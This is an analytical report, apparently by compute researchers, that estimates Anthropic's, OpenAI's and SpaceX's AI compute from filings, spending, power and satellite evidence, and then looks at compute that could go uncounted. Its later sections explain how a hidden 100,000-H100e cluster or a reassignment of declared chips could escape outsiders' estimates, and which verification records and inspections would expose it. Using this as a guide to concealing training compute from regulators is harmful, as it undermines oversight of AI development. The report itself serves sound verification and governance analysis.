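Epoch AI lists several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so the annual total understates its rate of spending in December. Its custom chips may have been cheaper to rent. Its Trainium2s do less computing per watt than Blackwells, so converting both fleets to H100e lowers Anthropic's share from 74 to 68 percent. The companies may also have measured power or spending differently.

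One known accounting difference makes the conflict worse. Anthropic's spending, unlike OpenAI's, includes the chips that serve the cloud companies' own customers. Those chips are about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute, and without them its spending would be only about 38 percent of OpenAI's. If OpenAI lowered the memo's estimate to make its rival look small, Anthropic's true capacity was higher and the gap is even wider.

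Anthropic's accounts made it possible to test these explanations. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites a Reuters review of the draft prospectus, which listed a compute and infrastructure expense of $7.33 billion for 2025. The press estimate of $6.8 billion was 7 percent lower, and some of that difference may be infrastructure other than rented chips. The expense was three times the 2024 figure, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, against a press estimate of $2.5 billion. Press reports had therefore been quite accurate, and the audited figure only raises Anthropic's spending from 42 to 45 percent of OpenAI's.

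The growth really did come late. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $5 billion, or 68 percent of the year's total, for the second half. The first half of 2026 cost $8.945 billion. Since $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter, the first quarter cost about $3.35 billion. Growth of 22 percent a quarter fits these figures:

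| Quarter | Compute expense |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $2.25 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.75 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.35 billion |

The estimated quarterly split for 2025 implies that Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year at the end of December. The same calculation for OpenAI, assuming steady growth, gave $24.5 billion. Accounting for late growth therefore raises Anthropic's spending to only 49 percent of OpenAI's, still well below 68 percent.

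Cheaper chips could account for the rest. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, it was paying

$12 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 1.19 million ≈ $1.15 per H100e-hour

The equivalent figure for OpenAI is about $1.61, so Anthropic would have been paying 29 percent less. Such a discount is plausible, because SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's v7 TPU costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar rated speed. Parekh cites a more direct estimate for a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana, where leasing 245 MW of computing capacity might cost roughly $200 million a month at disclosed long-term rates. At Epoch AI's average of 1,009 H100e per megawatt for Google's recent TPUs, that works out to $1.11 per H100e-hour.

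These prices make OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure plausible but don't prove it. If Anthropic had paid $1.61, as OpenAI did, it could have rented about 850,000 H100e for what it spent, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. At $1.00, it could have rented 1.37 million.

The filing also suggests that Anthropic had less compute at the end of 2024 than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI's figure was 209,000 H100e, based on a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year. Anthropic's spending more than doubled between the two halves of 2025, so the rate at the start of that year was probably closer to $3.1 billion, enough to rent about 180,000 H100e at Epoch AI's price. That is well within Epoch AI's interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

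Press reports had also said that Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, but it spent 7 percent less. Part of the money went to SpaceX under the two companies' May contract. Two months at the full monthly fee of $1.25 billion would have left $3.1 billion for every other supplier, less than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in the first quarter. Anthropic was expanding elsewhere too, so it probably didn't pay the full fee for both months. An analyst who subtracted the full $2.5 billion would have concluded that the rest of Anthropic's fleet was shrinking.

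### The forecast for 2026

Coverage of the prospectus focused mostly on dollar figures, and the most useful capacity figure came from Anthropic's talks with investors. In September the New York Times reported that Anthropic expected to have about 5 GW by the end of 2026 and roughly twice that a year later. The newspaper's sources said Anthropic had about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic计划年底拥有约5吉瓦可用算力，明年再翻番*.

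The 1.5 GW figure is close to OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW and would raise Epoch AI's median to about 1.3 million H100e. However, the sources were anonymous, and the memo, which had been public for five months, could have influenced them.

OpenAI's 2026 forecast of 3 to 4 GW for Anthropic looks much too low. A total of 5 GW would be 25 percent above the top of that range and 67 percent above the bottom. But a better forecast would have been hard to make in April. heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* cites a person close to Anthropic who then expected the company to reach 5 GW only "in the coming years".

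The SpaceX deal, for about 325,000 GPUs, explains part of the miss. If 200,000 were Hoppers and the other 125,000 were Blackwells, their IT power was

200,000 × 1,453 watts + 125,000 × 2,090 watts ≈ 552 MW

Anthropic also signed many other contracts. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites The Information's count of 14.8 GW in deals since October 2025, on top of the 1 to 2 GW Anthropic had reserved earlier. Much of the new capacity won't arrive until 2027 or later.

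The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 is consistent with a fleet of about 5 GW. At $1.15 to $1.61 per H100e-hour, that sum would pay for 5.0 to 7.0 million H100e for a year. Five gigawatts would power about 4.3 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, or 6.1 million if all the chips were GB200s. This is a loose check, because some of the money pays for buildings and power, and SpaceX charges far more than $1.61 per H100e-hour. The 5 GW was also still a plan for the end of December, and data centers often open late.

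### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Between September and November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion to $901 billion.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | A decade of expected spending with six partners, from the draft prospectus | Dina |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity | Forlini |
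| Roughly $800 billion | Compute commitments overall | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations running to 2045 | EconoTimes |

Some of the increase is real. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June, and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. Between the draft Reuters saw in September and the public filing in October, the commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX grew by almost $60 billion.

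The totals also cover different things. Forlini's total includes the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic estimates it will need for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. Purchase commitments and leases can overlap in the filing, so adding them may count some capacity twice. The end-of-June figures and the later agreements add up to $832 billion, close to the total of roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The amended filing in November raised Anthropic's own total from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes.

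Dates are also easy to get wrong. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025, but its purchase commitments and unstarted leases on that date came to only about $105 billion, so it must have signed most of the contracts later. An analyst who trusted the date would have estimated Anthropic's commitments at the time at about four times their true size.

Even a correct total of Anthropic's commitments is a poor guide to its chips. It commits to buildings first and chooses many of the chips later, and some of its power contracts run for 20 years while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. About 80 percent of the $518 billion either cannot be canceled or is owed however little Anthropic uses. If it spends less than the minimum with Google, for example, it owes Google the difference. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on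 the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would keep paying for idle chips, and an estimate based on its spending would overstate how much compute it was using.

### SpaceX's gigawatt

SpaceX's S-1, filed in May 2026, put the combined capacity of its two Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and 2, at about 1.0 GW. A later earnings presentation gave the same figure for 31 March. Epoch AI was already tracking both sites through satellite images and company statements. It counted 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1. At Colossus 2 it counted 110,000 Blackwells by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026.

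At 1,453 watts for each Hopper and 2,090 for each Blackwell, those chips would have needed

291 MW + 523 MW = 814 MW of IT power

SpaceX's figure is 1.23 times the chips' estimated power needs, and the two agree if SpaceX was quoting facility power. SpaceX may also have been describing what the sites could supply rather than what the installed chips would draw. Without the second 110,000 Blackwells, the chips would have needed only about 584 MW. SpaceX's figure would be 1.7 times that, at the very top of the usual range for facility power. The filing therefore makes it likely that most of the second 110,000 were in place by the end of March.

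It doesn't show how many were running three months earlier. Epoch AI's satellite model showed only the first 110,000 at Colossus 2 in January 2026, so its estimate of 635,000 H100e for the end of 2025 assumes only a one-in-three chance that the second batch was partly online. Epoch AI had estimated 615,000 when it launched its explorer.

The estimate and the S-1 are not fully independent, because many of Epoch AI's chip counts came from SpaceX. SpaceX's depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, offers another check. The charge for GPUs rose by $1.673 billion from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's chip counts and opening dates imply an increase of about $1.5 billion, assuming SpaceX spread the cost over six years, paid about $42,000 for each Hopper in a complete server and $50,000 for each Blackwell, and depreciated the Blackwells at Colossus 1 for half a year. Prices and lifetimes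 are uncertain enough to explain the difference, so the accounts broadly support the chip counts.

The S-1 was less helpful on the chips that SpaceX's AI lab rented, because it combined cloud spending with infrastructure costs. The two together rose by about $1.85 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used this increase and the lab's known rental of 20,000 H100s from Oracle to estimate the lab's compute outside Colossus at 30,000 to 120,000 H100e. The range is wide, but it adds little uncertainty to the estimate of the lab's total compute, because most of that total is in Colossus.

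By mid-2026 the harder task was working out how much of Colossus SpaceX had kept for itself. Epoch AI estimated the whole fleet at about 1.4 million H100e, or 1.1 million for SpaceX's lab after subtracting Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents. Anthropic's contract also covers about 95,000 GPUs in Colossus 2, which would be another 240,000 H100e if these are Blackwells. The chips that Google began renting in October account for 278,000. Subtracting both would leave SpaceX's lab with about 600,000, no more than it had at the end of 2025. But SpaceX had probably added chips in the meantime, since Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

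Anthropic has also agreed to rent more computing capacity from SpaceX since May. The first contract, at $1.25 billion a month for three years, is worth about $45 billion. The draft prospectus listed Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion through 2029, and the October filing listed them at up to $120.5 billion. The 325,000 GPUs in the first contract may therefore be less than half of what Anthropic will eventually rent from SpaceX.

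### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has revealed less about its finances through official filings. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reported at the end of June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share sale, which keeps its prospectus private. According to capefearadvisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them.

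According to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for the cost of serving customers. The two payments total $16.64 billion, only 2 percent more than the $16.3 billion that the press had reported for all of OpenAI's cloud spending.

The close match is partly luck. The payments to Microsoft may cover things other than computing, and they leave out Oracle, CoreWeave and any other cloud supplier. Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and the remaining $1.4 billion or so went to other suppliers. If that remainder and everything Microsoft received paid for computing, the total would be at least $18 billion. Epoch AI's estimate from spending would then rise from 1.64 million to about 1.8 million H100e. The accounts therefore support an estimate near the 1.74 million that Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's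 power, but they can't narrow it much.

The filings fit less well with Epoch AI's assumption that research took about half of OpenAI's computing budget, or roughly $8 billion. OpenAI recorded nearly $11 billion in payments to Microsoft alone as research and development. Unless much of that paid for something else, research used closer to two-thirds of the computing. This also matters because Epoch AI used OpenAI's research spending to judge how much compute Google DeepMind probably had.

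The best public figure for OpenAI's 2026 compute spending is the $50 billion in Greg Brockman's testimony, about three times the 2025 bill. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's compute would more than triple, since newer chips provide more compute per dollar. That inference is weaker if OpenAI had to rent much of the new capacity at 2026's higher prices.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that the longer-term compute spending OpenAI presented to investors rose by 43 percent between February and July. A rival still using the February figure by the summer would have underestimated OpenAI's plans.

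### What a landlord learns about a rival

The companies that rent chips to Anthropic can estimate its compute more accurately than any outside analyst. Amazon knows how many chips Anthropic rents, when they start running and how many more Anthropic has ordered, so it doesn't need satellite images to count the Trainiums in Indiana.

At the end of 2025 Amazon could probably account for more than half of Anthropic's capacity from its own records. Suppose it supplied 0.9 of 1.5 GW and could guess the other 0.6 GW to within 30 percent. Its error for the total would be

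0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 12 percent

Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic's power runs from 28 percent below the median to 37 percent above it. Amazon would know the exact mix of chips in its part of Anthropic's fleet.

Orders may be even more useful to a competitor. Anthropic secures compute 12 to 18 months before it is available, so a supplier can see how much Anthropic plans to grow long before the chips appear in any public estimate. Anthropic also warned shareholders that what Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn this way "could inform their competitive strategies", and that they could put their own needs first when chips are short. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, which gives them more information about its business.

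Google can see more of Anthropic's compute than the capacity it rents out directly, because it also designs the TPUs that Anthropic uses in other companies' data centers. Microsoft rents chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare parts of their fleets. Broadcom builds TPUs for Google, supplies OpenAI's first custom chips and leases equipment to Anthropic. It doesn't train a competing model, but it could probably estimate the three labs' growth better than they could estimate each other's.

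SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, and its own lab competes directly with Anthropic. It knows how many chips Anthropic uses in Colossus and what type they are, and it learns early when Anthropic wants more. Confidentiality terms may keep this information from SpaceX's researchers, but the executives who divide Colossus between customers and SpaceX's own lab need it. Either side can end the first contract on ninety days' notice, so SpaceX could also take that capacity back for its own models.

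No single cloud provider can see all of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic has built software that moves its work among different chips and cloud providers, so a drop in activity at Amazon could mean that the work had moved to Google. Amazon also sees a smaller share of the total as Anthropic adds suppliers. Anthropic expects nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 to come online by the end of 2026. Depending on whether that includes the chips already running, Amazon's Trainiums would supply between a fifth and two-fifths of a 5 GW fleet, down from about 60 percent a year earlier.

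Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that other companies build and operate for it. The first of these opened in 2026. This means landlords such as Fluidstack, which don't compete with it in AI models, know its capacity, rather than Amazon and Microsoft. Rivals can still learn about the sites from public sources. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned data-center developer, has announced the size and expected opening date of the 330 MW Louisiana campus. Only 245 MW of that is for computing, so a rival that didn't know this would overestimate the number of chips by a third.

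## Late 2026: how much compute could still go uncounted

The companies that rent compute to Anthropic know much of what it rents. Everyone else has to estimate a range, and that range is wide enough to include chips that nobody has credited to the right developer. These chips are uncounted compute, which is capacity that exists but is missing from outsiders' estimates for a given developer. They are often already in the world total under another company's name. Undeclared compute is capacity that a developer uses but leaves out of what it tells the public or the other parties to an agreement. If a lab reported a data center to a treaty partner but never mentioned it in public, the chips there would be declared, but analysts might still not count them.

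### Nvidia chips with no named owner

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of that compute, and SpaceX, CoreWeave and official buyers in China own smaller shares. Roughly a quarter, or about 3.3 million H100e, has no named owner in Epoch AI's data. That is nearly twice OpenAI's fleet at the time.

Most of these chips probably have ordinary owners. Neoclouds may hold more than half. Other buyers are part of what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, which covers projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own. These projects brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Many of the companies involved are themselves neoclouds, so adding the two groups would count some chips twice. The unnamed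 quarter probably also includes the chips diverted to China.

The missing names affect some lab estimates more than others. OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure covers the whole company, so it should include whatever OpenAI rents from small neoclouds. An analyst who added up the compute from OpenAI's known suppliers would miss that rented capacity.

### Sold but not yet running

If the deployment lag was one quarter, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. That is over twice OpenAI's fleet, but most of these chips were in transit, at server makers or being installed.

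The size of this gap is uncertain because there is little detailed evidence on deployment lags. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 781,000, so about 8 percent of its compute was not yet running. If every buyer had deployed chips as quickly, only 1.7 million H100e would have been idle worldwide. CoreWeave was probably faster than most, since it was installing chips within weeks by then.

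Applying one average lag to every chip can also give the wrong total. Epoch AI imagines an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million. With a uniform one-year lag, only the first 6.7 million would be running at the end of the year. In the extreme case, the number is

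⅓ × 20 million + ⅔ × 6.7 million ≈ 11 million

For a single company, the lag before chips are running can matter more than a large hidden cluster would. Epoch AI thinks between 55 and 88 percent of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, or 2.7 to 4.4 million H100 equivalents.

The gap is unlikely to include a stockpile of uninstalled chips that has been growing for years. Epoch AI argues that buyers who couldn't install their chips would eventually stop ordering more, so continued strong sales suggest that earlier chips were installed.

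The figures for 2026 have to be extrapolated from sales. The table extends the growth rate that You reports, 2.5 times a year, to the end of September. It also assumes that there is a one-quarter lag, that Nvidia still accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and that a quarter of Nvidia's compute is unassigned.

| Date | Sold | Running | Not yet running | Nvidia compute with no named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
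| End of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 4 million | 3.3 million |
| Middle of 2026 | 33 million | 26 million | 7 million | 5 million |
| End of September 2026 | 42 million | 33 million | 9 million | 7 million |

Two other estimates support the extrapolation. Li found that the rated speed of all chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, which would take the total from about 12 million H100e to 31 million. According to You, Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what Google supplied three quarters earlier. That increase almost exactly matches the growth rate the table assumes.

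The last column is less certain. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, which would leave a smaller share for unnamed owners. But other customers provided 44 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter, slightly more than their share of the Nvidia chips sold through 2025.

### A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e

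Suppose that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had been using a cluster of 100,000 H100e that no outsider knew about. The cluster would be about 8 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for the company, 1.19 million H100e. Adding it to that estimate would leave the total well inside the 90% interval, and adding five such clusters would still leave it below the upper bound.

Anthropic's spending wouldn't reveal the cluster either. At $1.15 to $1.61 per H100e-hour, renting it would cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. If $3.75 billion of that went to SpaceX for about 516,000 H100e and the rest paid for chips at $1.15 to $1.61 per H100e-hour, Anthropic was using roughly 2.3 to 3.0 million H100e. The cluster would now be 3 to 4 percent of its fleet.

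Yet 100,000 H100e is large compared with the training runs whose chip counts are public:

| Model | Chips used in training | Share of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 H800s | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,000 H100s | 1.3% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 20,000 H100s | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, never released) | 32,000 H100s | 2.7% |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the hidden cluster ran at 35 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, it could match that run in

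5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

With 16-bit arithmetic, it would take about 167 days. Labs have published little about their recent training runs, so the largest may have been much larger than Grok 4's. Still, an error too small to notice in an estimate of Anthropic's fleet could hide enough compute to train a model on the scale of Grok 4.

### Why the building is easier to find

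A cluster that size would need about 145 MW of IT power if it consisted of H100s. About 39,500 GB200s would provide the same computing speed and draw 83 MW. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes for chips, buildings and land, the project would cost between $3.1 billion and $5.5 billion.

In satellite images, an AI data center can be told from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans. For one Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, Epoch AI's method gives 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At about 30 MW per tower, an 83 MW cluster would need three or four towers.

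Analysts can often find a site before it opens. After The New York Times reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings there because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. The air-quality permits that generators usually need can show how many generators the owner plans to install and sometimes who the owner is.

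Analysts still find and measure sites of about 100,000 H100e, though these are now small compared with the largest. Colossus 1 set the world record at that size in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose latest count puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 103,000 H100e.

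Even so, the site database covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, when it had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December it had grown to 99 sites, but its estimated share had risen only to 46 percent (90% interval 30 to 79 percent) because the world total had grown too. The 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power. If they average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, as the five largest do, they hold around 17 million H100e, which leaves about 20 million at sites the database doesn't cover.

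Satellite images are also much better at revealing a new site than extra chips at a known one. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Another 83 MW at Anthropic's Indiana campus, which has 1,037 MW of IT power, would be well within that error.

Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with developers secret, so an analyst can find a data center without learning which developer uses it. The analyst could measure all 100,000 H100e correctly and still leave them out of Anthropic's total.

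### Kinds of gap

For labs that rent compute, the largest gap in the estimate probably comes from unnamed cloud customers, especially where a company such as Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes.

Private companies, including DeepSeek and most neoclouds, publish no accounts. This gap can close quickly when a company goes public, as it did for SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026. Joint ventures and financing vehicles also complicate the count, because the company that runs a data center may own only part of it.

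Older chips become harder to track when their first owners sell them, because Nvidia's revenue records only the first sale. This problem is likely to grow as the Hopper chips age, since Nvidia sold about 4 million of them outside China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. The H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022, is reaching that age now.

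Small sites are easier to miss than large ones. Epoch AI warns that many sites are below 100 MW and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. It also can't apply its cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Spreading chips across sites hinders large training runs but matters much less for serving customers or running small experiments.

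A developer can also move declared chips from serving customers to training, without hiding any. If research took half of OpenAI's compute, as Epoch AI assumes, the company used about 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025 and about 840,000 for serving customers. Moving 12 percent of the serving chips would add 100,000 H100e to training without changing OpenAI's chip purchases, leases or total power capacity. If research took two-thirds of the compute, as OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest, adding 100,000 H100e would take 17 percent of the serving chips. Meta could add the same amount by moving about an eighth of the chips that run its recommender systems. A company's accounts might later show that research spending had risen, but they wouldn't identify the training run.

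### Can totals bound a secret effort?

People who want governments to verify AI agreements often start from the supply chain. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this concentration helps make compute a practical target for regulation. If outsiders know how many chips exist and where most of them are, the number they can't locate limits how large a secret project could be.

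That limit helps in judging whether a very large project could stay hidden. A secret fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would have needed more than half of the Nvidia compute with no named owner. Neoclouds and sovereign projects account for so much of that compute that a secret fleet of this size seems unlikely.

The limit is much too loose to rule out an uncounted cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would be only half a percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. The 7 percent gap between Epoch AI's and Nvidia's sales figures would be about 900,000 H100e on a total of 13 million, enough for nine such clusters. The amount that could go uncounted also grows with the industry, since 7 percent of 42 million is almost 3 million H100e.

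Totals are even less reliable for China, where Huawei has a separate supply chain and the 90% interval for diverted chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide. Customs records help somewhat, and Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. But national shares don't show which developers use the chips.

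*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a verification system in which supply-chain monitoring is only one part. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that let inspectors check how they had trained it. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

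The first two parts deal with the case that totals can't address, a developer moving declared chips into a forbidden training run. If a run used k of a developer's N registered chips, and inspectors examined s chips at random, the chance of including at least one from the run would be

1 − (1 − k ÷ N)ˢ

If a run used 100,000 of 1.19 million chips, inspecting 35 at random would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip from the run. This assumes that every chip in the run kept a usable copy and that developers couldn't tamper with it. The method also can't find chips that are missing from the register, so it still depends on the supply-chain records.

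*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. Some, such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs data, are already used to estimate labs' compute and need little cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on inspectors entering data centers or chip factories, or on governments requiring new features in chips.

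*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on monitoring the chips and the people who work with them. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. It also notes that many of these technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

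How much the totals help depends on what an agreement forbids. If it banned secret fleets of several million H100e, chip counts and satellite images would already provide a meaningful check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e, a limit too low to enforce using estimates from sales, accounts or power.

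### Records that would narrow the range

The table shows roughly how much different records would have narrowed estimates for the end of 2025.

| Record | What it would narrow | Current 90% interval | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sales by final customer | Meta's own Nvidia chips | 1.42–2.37 million H100e | close to exact |
| Registry of chips by owner and site | Google DeepMind's compute | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.1–2.3 million |
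| Audited IT power | Anthropic's compute | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.03–1.40 million |
| Cloud companies' reports by customer | Anthropic's compute | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.15–1.23 million |

Nvidia already estimates who its final customers are, so it would need little new data to report sales by customer. The reports would show who owns most of the unattributed quarter, but not later resales or which developers rented the chips.

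A registry would track each chip after its first sale, which would help count resold and diverted hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version. A registry would do little to improve estimates of DeepMind's compute, which depend most on how Google divides its compute internally. It would also do little for estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute unless it recorded who uses each chip as well as who owns it.

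An audited power figure would remove more than half of the uncertainty about Anthropic's compute. The remaining uncertainty in the table comes from Anthropic's chip mix, which Epoch AI expects to supply between 747 and 1,019 H100e per megawatt. An audited count of each type of chip would remove most of this remaining uncertainty. But auditors would need suppliers' records to find capacity that the developer had left out.

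Reports from cloud companies would help most with labs that rent. The table assumes that these reports give exact figures for 90 percent of Anthropic's compute and that analysts can estimate the other 10 percent to within 30 percent. The error in the total is then 3 percent, or about 36,000 H100e, so analysts would notice an extra 100,000 H100e at one of the reporting companies.

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement for large clusters. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the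 order in January 2025.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a far lower threshold, but it covers only customers from China and several other countries. It doesn't require cloud companies to report what they rent to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that chips had ended up somewhere else. This would help track diverted chips but would not create a register of the much larger number that stay in the United States.

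The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used to train a model instead of the developer's chips. The developer of a covered general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer knows that it will. At 35 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach that number in about 40 hours.
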